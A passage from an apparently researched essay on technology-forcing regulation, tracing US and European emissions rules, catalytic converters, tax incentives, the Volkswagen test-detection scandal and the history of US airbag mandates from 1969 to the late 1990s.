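Hahn had been asking since January 1965 for an investigation of the carmakers' dealings with one another. A federal grand jury investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. In January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil suit instead, accusing the association and its members of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying other people's patents on them.

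In September 1969, before the suit came to trial, the parties announced a settlement in which the carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine. The settlement ended the patent pact. According to a 1981 order in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.*, it also barred the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from presenting a united front to regulators. States and cities objected because a trial verdict would have helped them sue for damages. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the deal anyway in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The judge left the grand jury's evidence with the Justice Department, where people suing the carmakers could subpoena it if they showed good cause.

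No court ruled on whether the companies had conspired illegally. The internal memos are strong evidence that they coordinated their timetable, but weaker evidence of how much cleaner the air would otherwise have been. The pact also spread at least one useful design. Midway through the 1967 model year, American Motors and others switched from air pumps to Chrysler's cheaper package, which they could copy for free.

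The settlement stopped the companies from sharing research on emissions, which left regulators with what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an "information vacuum" about what was technically possible. The court loosened the terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which allowed lawful joint research but still forbade agreements to delay a device. That judgment was to expire after five years.

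### The Clean Air Act of 1970

The federal government set its first exhaust limits for 1968 models, copying California's for most cars. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history. They required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 than 1970 models did, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976 than 1971 models did. No car on sale could meet the limits, which were 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

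The industry had told federal officials in November 1969 that a milder set of limits proposed for 1975 was feasible, but it fought the new ones hard. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the new limits "could prevent continued production of automobiles" and do "irreparable damage to the American economy" (quoted in Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*).

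The Clean Air Act set a performance standard that carmakers could meet with any type of technology, as the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes. Popular histories often say instead that the law required catalytic converters. For example, Distillations' *Clean Machine* (2015) says that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mandated them on all cars from the 1975 model year.

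Honda used that freedom to develop the CVCC engine, which met the original 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in government tests without a converter. A spark lit a fuel-rich mixture in a small extra chamber beside each cylinder, and the flame spread into a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder, which burned slowly and almost completely. Honda also adapted the design to a large Chevrolet V8, partly to answer the objection that it worked only in small cars. A law that required converters would have given Honda no reason to develop the engine. Honda later fitted converters when the limits on nitrogen oxides tightened.

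### The court case and the delays

The Act let the head of the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them in time. Several companies applied. The administrator, William Ruckelshaus, turned them down in May 1972, and they took the agency to court.

In February 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, a federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA. The carmakers had shown that no car had yet stayed within the limits for 50,000 miles, the distance the Act required. The EPA had predicted success by adjusting the available test results with its own assumptions about future catalysts and fuel. The court held that once the carmakers had made their case, the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable, and that the EPA hadn't done so.

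The judges also considered wrongly refusing a delay much worse than wrongly granting one. An unnecessary delay would make the air somewhat dirtier for a year, but refusing a necessary one might force the EPA to shut down a major carmaker, or to back down at the last minute and so penalize the firms that had tried hardest to comply. Technology-forcing rules generally face this problem, because a regulator cannot easily carry out a threat that would close a large employer.

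In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay but set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California. The interim limits were loose enough for the industry to survive but strict enough that most carmakers needed converters. The EPA and Congress later granted further delays, so the full cut in hydrocarbons did not apply until 1980 and the full cut in carbon monoxide until 1981. Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 gram per mile, effective in 1981.

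The carmakers were therefore right that they could not meet the original limits on time, at least not across all their models, but their predictions of economic ruin were wrong. They made most of the emissions cut they had called impossible, about five years late. The equipment was expensive, however. The EPA later estimated that a 90 percent cut cost about $746 a car, or roughly $7.5 billion a year if Americans bought ten million cars annually.

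### Lead-free gasoline

The converter also depended on removing lead from gasoline, which no carmaker could do alone. Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer, built converters for cars in the early 1950s, but oil companies added lead to gasoline to make engines run smoothly, and the lead coated the catalyst until it stopped working. Houdry turned to forklifts and industrial chimneys, which did not have this problem.

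Carmakers had no reason to sell converters while every pump dispensed leaded gasoline, and oil companies had no reason to spend money refining unleaded gasoline of the same quality until cars needed it. The EPA solved both problems by requiring larger gas stations to sell unleaded gasoline from July 1974, just before the 1975 models arrived, and by forbidding stations to pump leaded gasoline into cars with converters. This supports mandates for a reason that has little to do with buyers' willingness to pay, since a subsidy for converters would have achieved little until someone also arranged a supply of unleaded gasoline.

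Most 1975 models had converters. These early converters treated carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but not nitrogen oxides. The three-way converter, which carmakers introduced widely in 1981, treats all three pollutants, but only if the engine mixes air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion. A sensor therefore measures the oxygen left in the exhaust, and a small computer keeps correcting the mixture. The same electronics later helped engineers get more power and better mileage from an engine. In 1995 a member of GM's Camaro design team credited "the regs" with all three improvements.

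### Did the law cause the invention?

Catalytic converters existed before the Act. Houdry had one about 20 years earlier, and California certified three in 1964. But in 1970 nobody had a converter that would last 50,000 miles in ordinary drivers' cars and that factories could make by the million. GM alone put 5,000 people to work on developing one.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell looked for the law's influence in 2,098 successful American patent applications on car emission controls from 1970 to 1998. Applications surged in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade, stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s and then rose again. The researchers measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car in the preceding years. They compared this with each firm's patenting and let the relationship differ from period to period. The relationship was positive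 and statistically significant in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two toughest laws. It held for suppliers as well as carmakers.

The result depends heavily on the method. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007), a companion paper by the same researchers, used nearly the same patents but estimated a single average relationship for 1968 to 1998, and found nothing significant. The researchers attribute this to the 1980s, when the cost of the equipment stayed high but no new rules arrived, so firms had little reason to invent more. That is reasonable, since a rule that firms already meet should not force further invention. But the method that did find an effect relies on a few years at a time, and its data start in the year the Act passed, so it cannot compare patenting before and after. The timing of the surge and the companies' laboratory work together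 make a strong case that the law sped up development, though the patent counts alone would make only a moderate one.

To explain why the law succeeded despite its delays, Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared it with the airbag rule that American regulators first proposed in 1969, which had a very different result. They argued that the way a government carries out such a policy greatly affects the outcome. As Lee and colleagues summarize their view, the EPA was more credible than the road safety agency because it needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines, while the safety agency could postpone its own. This slightly overstates the difference, since the EPA could grant a one-year suspension by itself. But a carmaker in 1972 could hope for at most one extra year without persuading Congress, which was too short to justify stopping work on converters.

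Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, calculate that air pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99 percent since standards began in 1967, and they attribute most of the fall to the standards. They also find that the standards are not the cheapest way to clean the air, because most of the pollution comes from old cars and a rule for new cars does nothing to get old ones off the road. In their analysis, higher registration fees for dirty vehicles would do more good because owners would scrap those vehicles sooner. Such fees do not need new technology, so they complement a technology-forcing rule but could hardly have replaced one in 1970.

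### Owners who undid the converter

A converter works without any action by the driver, but a driver can still disable it. Leaded gasoline usually cost a few cents a gallon less than unleaded. At a saving of five cents a gallon, a driver who burned 600 gallons a year would have saved $30. The lead would have ruined the converter, but the device did nothing for the driver. Carmakers gave cars with converters a narrow fuel inlet that would not accept the nozzle of a leaded pump. Some drivers used a funnel or knocked out the restrictor. Others removed the converter, often because they thought it reduced the engine's power.

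EPA surveys in the early 1980s found leaded fuel in more than one in ten of the cars that required unleaded, and found that a smaller share had lost their converters. Federal law at first banned only manufacturers and dealers from disabling emission controls. Congress extended the ban to repair shops in 1977 and to car owners only in 1990. Leaded gasoline for cars became illegal after 1995, which ended the temptation to use the wrong fuel.

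In the early 1980s only about 14 percent of Americans regularly wore seat belts, which might save their own lives, while well over 80 percent left their catalytic converters working, which did almost nothing for them. The difference is probably effort, since a belt has to be fastened on every trip, while a converter keeps working unless someone deliberately disables it. People are far more likely to put up with a safeguard that works by default than to operate one themselves, even when the one they have to operate would benefit them more.

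California had already learned that car owners would put up with only so much. Its early program also required owners to add crankcase devices to used cars. In December 1964 the state mailed out a notice that hardly anyone could understand, demanding a sworn statement under penalty of perjury. The public was furious, and the legislature soon limited the requirement so that most older cars needed the device only when they were sold. It also capped the cost at $65.

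### Tax breaks in West Germany and the Netherlands

Western Europe got cars with catalytic converters about ten years after America. In West Germany, reports of dying forests alarmed the public in the early 1980s and changed minds, as many people blamed car exhaust. In June 1985, after the government had already acted, Seiffert, a Volkswagen engineer, suggested in *Status of German/European Exhaust Emission Legislation* that cars contributed less to the damage than the public assumed.

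West Germany decided in 1983 to adopt the American limits, and in September 1984 it set January 1989 as the date. According to *Germany's Program Addressing Motor Vehicle Air Pollution* (1985), anyone who bought a car that met the limits before then would pay no road tax for two to ten years, depending on the size of the car. The tax rose with engine size, and in 1987 the government used a reference rate of 18.80 marks a year per 100 cubic centimeters. If the smallest cars got the longest exemption, as would make sense, then at that rate ten years for a one-liter car was worth about 1,900 marks and two years for a three-liter car about 1,100.

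West Germany could not impose its limits on imported cars on its own, because it belonged to a common market. Makers of small cars elsewhere in Europe feared the cost of converters, which would raise the price of a cheap car by a much larger percentage than that of an expensive one. The European Community's environment ministers reached a compromise in March 1985. According to The Press' *E.E.C. opts for ‘clean’ cars* (1985), new limits would apply to big cars by 1989, medium ones by 1993 and the smallest by 1994. Every member country would sell unleaded gasoline by 1989, and governments could offer limited tax incentives in the meantime.

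German buyers responded quickly, but most did not choose the cleanest cars. The law also recognized cars that met weaker European limits and a third group, classed as conditionally low in pollution. The shares below come from the official registration tables, *Neuzulassungen und Bestand schadstoffreduzierter Personenkraftwagen* and its next edition.

| Share of new West German cars | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
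|---|---|---|---|
| Met American limits | 5.5% | 17.8% | 25.9% |
| Met European limits | 5.0% | 23.5% | 32.3% |
| Conditionally low in pollution | 0.8% | 14.6% | 24.2% |
| All recognized categories | 11.3% | 55.9% | 82.4% |

In the bottom row, four in five new cars counted as low in pollution, but only about a quarter met the limits that required a converter in a gasoline car. The share with converters was lower still, because diesel cars could meet the American limits of the day without one. Around the start of 1986, diesels made up nearly two-thirds of the cars on West German roads that met those limits.

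The tax breaks were also expensive. In 1987 the German government told parliament that relief for older cars alone was costing it about 375 million marks a year. Of the 3.5 million diesel cars on the road, about 3.06 million counted as low in pollution. Most of these must have qualified without any new equipment, so much of the money probably rewarded people for cars they already owned.

How much of the shift came from the tax breaks is hard to say, because carmakers and buyers also knew that a requirement was on its way. The manufacturers' own accounts suggest that both the money and American experience mattered. Opel, GM's German subsidiary, spent more than a billion marks on converters and cleaner cars, according to Stellantis, its present owner. It made converters standard in 1989, and an Opel manager whom Motown India quotes gave customers' tax breaks as one reason and access to GM's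 know-how as another. The registration figures fit this. In 1987 about 33 percent of new cars from German makers met the American limits, compared with 11 percent of those from foreign makers. German companies sold many cars in the United States and had been fitting converters to them for years. (They also sold more diesels and more large cars than most of their foreign rivals, which explains part of the gap.)

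The German subsidy therefore paid for a device that already existed because of the American mandate. It is good evidence that tax breaks can spread a finished device that has almost no private benefit for its buyers, but poor evidence that they could have led to its development.

From 1986, the Netherlands similarly lowered the purchase tax on cleaner cars and financed the cut with a surcharge on dirtier ones, so the scheme cost the treasury much less than an outright subsidy. When the Dutch government proposed in 1989 to favor small cars that met the American limits, the European Commission at first challenged the plan as a distortion of trade. The challenge was unpopular, and the European Parliament was threatening to block weak limits for small cars. That summer the member governments agreed to limits for small cars about as strict as America's, and in 1991 they extended this approach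 to all new cars.

The German government kept offering tax breaks until the requirement took effect. It stopped subsidizing new cars with engines above two liters in October 1988, when they no longer needed the help, and a 1989 bill in the Bundestag offered a temporary exemption for smaller ones registered between January 1990 and July 1991. From January 1, 1993, almost every newly registered car had to meet limits that in practice required a three-way converter in a gasoline car, as the government told the Bundestag in December 1992. The tax breaks had made the mandate easier to accept by giving the industry several years to build up production and filling stations time to install unleaded pumps. The mandate was still necessary, because without it or the exemption, a buyer in 1993 would have had no more reason to pay for a converter than a driver in Los Angeles had in 1953.

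### Cars that recognized the test

Exhaust limits depend on reliable tests. On September 18, 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

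Repeating the official test could not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 because they put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen had already paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle American charges that some of its 1973 models had switches that cut off emission controls under certain conditions.

Performance standards encourage this kind of behavior because compliance depends on the test result, and a company may find it cheaper to manipulate the result than to improve the car. A design standard is harder to cheat in this way because an inspector can look for the required device. But an inspector would have found pollution-control devices in place on the Volkswagens.

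Tax breaks have the same problem, because a government has to decide which cars qualify. Germany temporarily exempted diesel cars from road tax if they met the newest European limits early. FÖS (2016), a German research group that studies environmental taxes, estimated that 10 to 18 million euros of this relief went to cars that should not have received it, because their official figures for nitrogen oxides were wrong. Since 2017 the European Union has required new models to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments as well as one in the laboratory. Traffic and weather make each drive different, so the software has no fixed routine to recognize.

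## Airbags: twenty years of dispute, then a rush of buyers, 1969 to 1998

In 1969 American safety regulators wanted crash protection that, like a catalytic converter, would work without any help from the driver, because few people buckled the seat belts that had just become compulsory in new cars. That July the agency that became NHTSA announced that it might require "inflatable occupant restraint systems," or something that protected people equally well, in new vehicles by January 1972. Regulators called equipment that works without any action by the occupant "passive restraints" and later "automatic protection."

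The plan was a technology-forcing rule, since no carmaker yet sold an airbag. Ford engineers had described one in January 1968, after 42 sled tests and one barrier crash. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) recounts an August 1969 public meeting where the three largest carmakers praised the idea and asked for more time. GM reported that a dummy of a six-year-old child had been resting against the instrument panel when an inflating bag threw it backward with lethal force. Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag outside the hall, but it did not inflate when he pushed the button.

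### Delays, 1971 to 1974

In March 1971 the agency issued a rule that would have required carmakers, from August 1973, to provide automatic protection for front-seat occupants in a 30-mile-per-hour head-on crash. The next month Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon about the cost of safety rules. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic adviser, later testified that the president told him to order the transportation secretary, John Volpe, "to stop those [airbag] regulations." Volpe objected strenuously but won only a compromise. A revised rule postponed the requirement to August 1975 and let carmakers install the ignition interlock in the meantime.

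Carmakers also challenged the rule in court. In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could require technology that was not yet fully developed. But it sent the rule back for revision because the agency had described its crash-test dummy too loosely for different laboratories to get the same results. In 1974 the public revolt against the interlock made Congress wary of any device that seemed to force safety on people, so it gave itself 60 days to veto any future rule that required something other than seat belts.

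### General Motors tries to sell airbags

GM was at first the most optimistic of the American carmakers about airbags. In 1971 it showed films of airbags and automatic belts to 630 recent car buyers near Chicago. About half preferred airbags at almost every stage of the study, even after hearing GM's price estimates. A year later Chrysler surveyed 270 couples in Kansas City, of whom 84 percent preferred seat belts and 3 percent airbags. Chrysler had given them a statement that listed many disadvantages of airbags and few of belts. Most people knew nothing about airbags, so their answers depended heavily on what the company told them.

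GM then offered airbags as an option on some of its large cars for the 1974 to 1976 model years. It had planned to sell 100,000 a year but sold barely 10,000 in all. The company said it had spent $60 million on the system and lost $250 on each one sold.

Albaum argues that this was hardly a test, because neither GM nor the regulator made a serious effort to promote the airbags. The 1973 oil crisis had also cut sales of the big cars that offered them. Both points are fair, but a telephone survey that GM commissioned suggests that publicity was not the only problem. Of 475 people who had bought full-size 1975 Oldsmobiles, 68 percent were at least somewhat aware of the option, 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. About a third said they would have a great deal of interest at $100, but only 1 percent said so at $300.

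Those buyers also had almost no experience to go on, since airbags had inflated in only 14 real crashes by July 1974. That summer, the insurer Allstate bought newspaper space to tell the story of a doctor who believed airbags had saved him and his wife, but this was only one case. The trial therefore showed that few people would pay full price for an unfamiliar device, but not what they would do once they knew it worked.

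GM dropped the option after 1976. By then the main suppliers, including Eaton and Allied Chemical, had stopped production work. Allied told the regulator that it did not expect to produce airbags on any meaningful scale without a federal mandate.

### A bargain, a new mandate and the Supreme Court

William Coleman, transportation secretary under President Ford, worried that the public would reject airbags as it had rejected the interlock, so in January 1977 he negotiated a much larger trial instead of imposing a mandate. According to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), GM agreed to build 300,000 cars with airbags, Ford 140,000 and Mercedes-Benz 900. Buyers would pay about $100 for a full set of front airbags, and three insurers promised a 30 percent discount on medical coverage.

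The trial never took place. The carmakers had negotiated a clause releasing them if the government required automatic protection, and in June 1977 Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, imposed such a requirement. His rule would have covered the largest cars first and all cars by the 1984 model year. Adams asked the companies to continue the trial voluntarily, but only Volkswagen, which had promised automatic belts, largely did. The trial would have put more than 40 times as many airbag cars on the road as GM had sold, and would have shown within a few years how well airbags worked and whether buyers would pay $100 for them. The mandate that replaced it did not put airbags on the road either.

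Because of cost, nearly every major carmaker planned by 1981 to comply with the rule by installing automatic belts, most of which occupants could detach. The Reagan administration, which wanted to relieve a struggling car industry, delayed the rule and then rescinded it in October 1981. Raymond Peck, the head of NHTSA, argued that people might unhook the belts, in which case the rule would impose costs and save few lives.

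State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, challenged the decision. In June 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court ruled that the rescission was "arbitrary and capricious," the legal term for an agency decision that is not properly reasoned. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should have seriously considered requiring airbags or belts that people could not detach, and it had not. NHTSA now needed a much better argument to drop the rule, though the Court did not order the government to require airbags.

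Insurers had become the strongest commercial supporters of airbags. William Haddon, who had begun the airbag program as the first head of the safety agency, took over IIHS in 1969. In the mid-1970s, inflation was raising the cost of claims while regulators held premiums down, and Haddon and an Allstate lawyer persuaded insurers that automatic protection could control their costs. The rescission would probably have stood if no opponent had been willing to pay for years of litigation.

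### The 1984 rule

Elizabeth Dole, the next transportation secretary, issued a new rule on July 11, 1984. It required each carmaker to put automatic protection into a rising share of its cars.

| Cars built from | Share that needed automatic protection | Share if the maker used only airbags |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | 10% | 6.7% |
| September 1987 | 25% | 16.7% |
| September 1988 | 40% | 26.7% |
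| September 1989 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is lower in the first three years because of a credit. A car counted as one and a half cars if it protected the driver with something other than an automatic belt and gave the front passenger any kind of automatic protection. A company that built a million cars in the first year therefore needed either 100,000 cars with automatic belts or about 67,000 with airbags.

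The credit was too small to make airbags the cheaper choice. NHTSA estimated that automatic belts would cost $40 a car and a full set of front airbags $320. At those prices, the belt option would have cost about $4 million and the airbag option about $21 million. Airbags would have been cheaper only if each airbag car had counted as more than eight cars. The credit could help a company that already wanted to install airbags for other reasons, but it gave other companies no reason to install them.

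Lower insurance premiums could not cover the cost of airbags either. NHTSA put the total cost of front airbags at $364 over the life of a car, including the extra fuel to carry them, and the saving on premiums at $76 to $158. Even an insurer that passed on everything it saved could have covered less than half of the cost. The premium savings do not include the value of a longer life and of avoiding pain, which is most of what a buyer gets from an airbag.

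The rule also included a provision that critics called the trapdoor. The requirement for automatic protection would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. NHTSA's forecasts gave some support to relying on belt laws instead. It estimated that front airbags in every car would save about 4,400 to 9,000 lives a year, given the low rate of belt use at the time. Belt laws in every state would save 5,900 to 7,500 without new equipment in the cars if 70 percent of people obeyed them, but only 2,800 to 3,600 if 40 percent did.

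Carmakers set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby for belt laws. Insurers and safety groups also wanted belt laws, but not ones that would cancel the requirement for automatic protection. They therefore lobbied for laws that did not meet at least one of the federal conditions, which included a fine of at least $25. New Jersey set a maximum fine of $20, and California wrote its law to end immediately if the federal government counted it toward the two-thirds.

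By September 1986, states with half the country's people had belt laws, but a federal appeals court noted that the laws apparently did not meet the federal rule's conditions. The deadline passed in April 1989, and the automatic protection requirement took effect for all 1990 models. The country therefore got both belt laws and automatic protection, although the rule had offered them as alternatives. The fight also weakened the belt laws, most of which allowed only secondary enforcement.

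### Ford's request

In October 1984 Ford asked NHTSA to count a car that had an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the front passenger. NHTSA agreed in August 1985 to count it as one car during the phase-in. In June 1986 Ford asked to extend the concession beyond 1989. It said it did not have enough engineers to put automatic protection in every model and solve the problems of passenger airbags at the same time. The most serious problem was the danger to children close to the dashboard. Ford argued that airbags would disappear without the extension.

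NHTSA first sent Ford to talk to IIHS, and the insurers on the IIHS board decided to support Ford's request. The consumer advocates Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow opposed it because they believed Ford could afford the engineering and was exaggerating the difficulties. In March 1987 NHTSA extended the concession to September 1993.

This mattered more than the earlier credit because it removed half the engineering work as well as part of the cost. In 1990 a carmaker could comply fully by installing a driver airbag, which NHTSA had priced at $220, without changing the passenger's side. Ford told a Senate committee that its annual production of driver airbags would be closer to a million than to half a million. GM said it could reach nearly three million by the 1992 model year. These promises were not binding, but the companies largely kept them.

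### Buyers change their minds

Ford's first attempt to sell airbags to the public went about as badly as GM's. Ford offered a driver airbag on the 1986 Ford Tempo and Mercury Topaz, two ordinary family cars, for more than $800. By February 1987 it had sold 749 cars with the airbag. Dealers were unenthusiastic, partly because they had to order the cars specially. In May 1987 Ford temporarily cut the price from $815 to $295, a little above NHTSA's estimate for mass production. Mercedes-Benz, whose customers cared less about the price, was already selling as many cars with airbags as it could supply. By the 1986 model year it had made the driver airbag standard on all the cars it sold in the United States.

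Insurers' discounts did little to favor airbags over belts. The Insurance Services Office, which filed rates for many companies, gave 30 percent off injury coverage for automatic belts but only 20 percent for a driver airbag. In 1988 insurance data showed no real difference in injury costs between cars with and without airbags, so insurers had little basis for larger discounts. In April of that year, USAA went further and paid policyholders $300 if they bought an optional airbag, which covered roughly the full price Ford charged after its price cut. On the whole, insurers did more to promote airbags in court and in Washington than through their premiums.

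Liability also mattered less than either side had expected. Carmakers had long feared lawsuits over airbags that injured people. After the phase-in began, they also faced hundreds of suits from people injured in cars without airbags, according to *The Deployment of Car Manufacturers into a Sea of Product Liability*, a 1997 law review note. All four federal appeals courts that considered the question ruled for the carmakers, because federal rules had let carmakers choose other equipment. But Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director, said fear of litigation was one reason Ford wanted the people in its cars to be restrained, so the threat had some effect even though most of the suits failed.

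In May 1988 Iacocca, who now ran Chrysler and had fought airbags for 17 years, announced that Chrysler would make them standard equipment. Chrysler ran full-page advertisements with the line "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" Ford soon announced airbags for both front seats of the 1989 Lincoln Continental and driver airbags in 11 of its lines for the following year.

On March 12, 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons with driver airbags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia. Both drivers walked away, although only one had worn a belt. Chrysler built a national television campaign around the crash, and newspapers ran many similar stories. Helen Petrauskas, a senior Ford executive, believed such reports created more demand than any company's marketing. In a national survey late that year, two-thirds of people had recently seen or heard an advertisement about airbags, and half of those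 wanted a car with one, though only 2 percent had one.

| Model year | New American cars with airbags |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Just over 500,000 |
| 1990 | 2.3 million, or 27% |
| 1994 | 91% of models for the driver, 63% for both front seats |
| 1995 | Almost all for the driver, 90% for both front seats |

In December 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags for both front seats in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks (pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles) a year later. There was little debate, and carmakers objected mainly to the timetable and to the law's specifying a device rather than a result. Albaum dates the requirement for cars to the 1995 model year, which would make the figures in the table look like mere compliance with the law. But he also reports that the original bill set a date of September 1995 and that carmakers won more time, so September 1997, which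 also appears in the 1997 note, is more likely to be right.

Light trucks are the clearest evidence that demand had overtaken the law. The federal schedule required automatic protection in only 20 percent of 1995 light trucks, but 85 percent of that year's light trucks had a driver airbag, though only 18 percent had one for the passenger.

Price had also become much less of an obstacle. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004) found in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that the cost of airbags fell dramatically as production grew. During the dispute, carmakers had tended to overestimate future costs, sometimes deliberately, by assuming low production volumes, while the government and safety advocates had often underestimated them. Carmakers passed most of the cost on to buyers, and the effect on total sales was negligible, although GM had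 predicted in 1975 that a mandate would cut sales by 5 percent and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs.

### Who deserves the credit?

Mannering and Winston attribute the spread of airbags to buyers' growing willingness to pay for them, and conclude that the case casts doubt on the value of car safety regulation generally. Albaum replies that they ignore the 1980s, when few people bought airbags and government kept them from being abandoned. Albaum says himself that he is not neutral. He was an officer of a car insurance company and sat on the board of IIHS, which supported his book.

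The years from 1990 to 1995 fit Mannering and Winston's account well. The law let carmakers use automatic belts, which cost far less, but carmakers chose airbags because customers wanted them. They also put airbags in most light trucks before the law required it. Side airbags then spread without a requirement. Volvo introduced them in its 1995 models, and by the end of 2002 about a third of new American vehicles had them.

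But buyers in 1990 could hear about airbags from survivors only because about half a million cars with airbags were already on the road. Albaum explains how they got there. Suppliers entered the business in the late 1960s because they expected a mandate, and most left when it did not arrive. In the early 1980s Peck, who rescinded the rule, used persuasion and federal contracts to keep a small airbag industry going. Then the 1984 rule required every carmaker to install some kind of automatic protection, and Ford's concession made a driver airbag a practical way to comply. A carmaker that chose an airbag in 1990 paid only the difference in price between the airbag and the automatic belt it would otherwise have installed.

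Evidence from Europe supports parts of both arguments. Around 1991, European car magazines began reporting that airbags helped even people who always wore belts. By 1993 carmakers in Germany, Britain and other northern countries were competing over them, and observers expected 40 to 50 percent of new European cars to have driver airbags in 1995. No European government required them. So a proven airbag could spread through demand alone, at least where people cared about safety. There was little interest in Italy, Spain or much of France. But American rules had helped bring airbags into mass production, and the magazines could draw on evidence from American crashes. Unlike the catalytic converter, an existing technology that West Germany promoted with tax breaks, airbags needed no public money because the buyer got most of the benefit.

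The slower spread in Europe was not necessarily a failure. Most drivers in the northern countries already wore seat belts, so an airbag was worth less to them than to the average American.

European sales also give some reason to doubt Albaum's claim that airbags would have disappeared without American regulators. By 1984 Mercedes had sold about 25,000 cars in Europe with a driver airbag, including 17 percent of the large S-class cars it sold in Germany. Airbags might have survived as a luxury and reached ordinary cars later. Nobody can say how much later, but Ford's experience with the Tempo suggests it could have been many years.

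Another reason to doubt that the market was efficient is that buyers learned about airbags largely from people whom airbags had saved, and those stories gave too favorable a picture. In a survey that Harvard researchers released in March 1997, 59 percent of respondents believed that airbags saved more children than they killed, when in fact they killed more than they saved. Buyers had undervalued airbags in 1975, but by the mid-1990s many overvalued passenger-side airbags.

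### Children and small adults

The harm came mainly from the force of the bag. The federal test required an airbag to protect an unbelted dummy of an average-sized man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier, so the bag had to fill before his body reached it and be firm enough to stop him. Anyone within a few inches of the cover when the bag burst out took its full force. Sudden braking before a crash could throw an unbelted child that close, and a baby in a rear-facing seat was already that close.

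GM had warned of this in 1969, and tests on baboons for the company in 1972 showed that an airbag could kill a small body out of position. GM engineers then reported good results with slower inflation and softer fabric, and supporters of airbags came to treat the problem as minor. In 1975 IIHS observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found only 123 in places where an airbag would strike them early. That is under 3 percent, but with tens of millions of cars on the road, some children were bound to be killed. In 1984 the government acknowledged that it could not promise that an airbag would never kill a child.

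Passenger airbags were uncommon until September 1993, when Ford's concession ended and carmakers had to provide automatic protection on the passenger's side as well. Most chose airbags. Airbags began killing children that year, often in crashes so slow that nobody else was badly hurt. By November 1997 the official count was 87 people killed by airbags, 49 of them children, against about 2,620 lives saved. Of the 61 infants and children killed by June 1998, 40 were apparently unrestrained and at least ten were in rear-facing seats. Airbags had also killed 40 drivers by then, 30 of them women, many of whom were short and sat close to the wheel.

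A count of deaths in slow crashes leaves out any children whom passenger airbags saved in fast ones, so IIHS compared fatal crashes in cars with passenger airbags to those in cars with only driver airbags. In September 1996 it reported that passenger deaths in frontal and near-frontal crashes were 18 percent lower with the airbag, but that deaths of children under ten in frontal crashes were 33 percent higher than expected. A month later NHTSA reported similar results for adults and about 13.5 percent more deaths among children under 13. It left the figure for children out of its press release.

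Regulators and carmakers share the blame. The regulator had designed its test for people who did not wear belts, and the test left companies limited room to make the bags gentler. European carmakers, who could assume that most people were belted, often used driver airbags 30 to 50 percent smaller than American ones. Reviews of small samples of European crashes found none of the serious problems seen in America. But no rule forced American companies to choose airbags for passengers in 1993. They could have used automatic belts, and Ford had cited the danger to children when it asked for more time. By 1993 they were competing for buyers who wanted two airbags, and none of them held off on passenger airbags.

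### Softer airbags

In March 1997 NHTSA allowed carmakers to use a gentler test, in which a sled slowed the unbelted dummy more gradually than a barrier crash would. Airbags could then inflate with 20 to 35 percent less force. The agency thought this might cause more deaths among unbelted teenagers and adults than it prevented among children. It went ahead partly because it gave priority to children and partly because it feared that the children's deaths would turn the public against airbags. Most American cars had the less forceful airbags by the 1998 model year.

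The government, carmakers and insurers also ran a campaign to get children into the back seat. People in a group at special risk could apply for a switch to turn an airbag off, but few wanted one. By October 1999, when the country had tens of millions of cars with airbags, NHTSA had approved 57,183 requests and garages had reported installing 11,195 switches.

Deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to 24 in 1999 and 6 in 2002, even though many more cars had airbags each year. Some of the fall must have come from higher belt use and from moving children to the back seat. But the deaths after 1998 were disproportionately in older cars with the stronger bags, which suggests that the redesign helped too. The feared rise in adult deaths did not appear. In 2003 a panel of carmakers, government officials and safety groups reviewed several statistical studies, most of which found that the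 softer bags were slightly more effective overall. The original test had therefore required more force than people needed, and the government took more than three years after the first child deaths to change it.

### Less protection than promised

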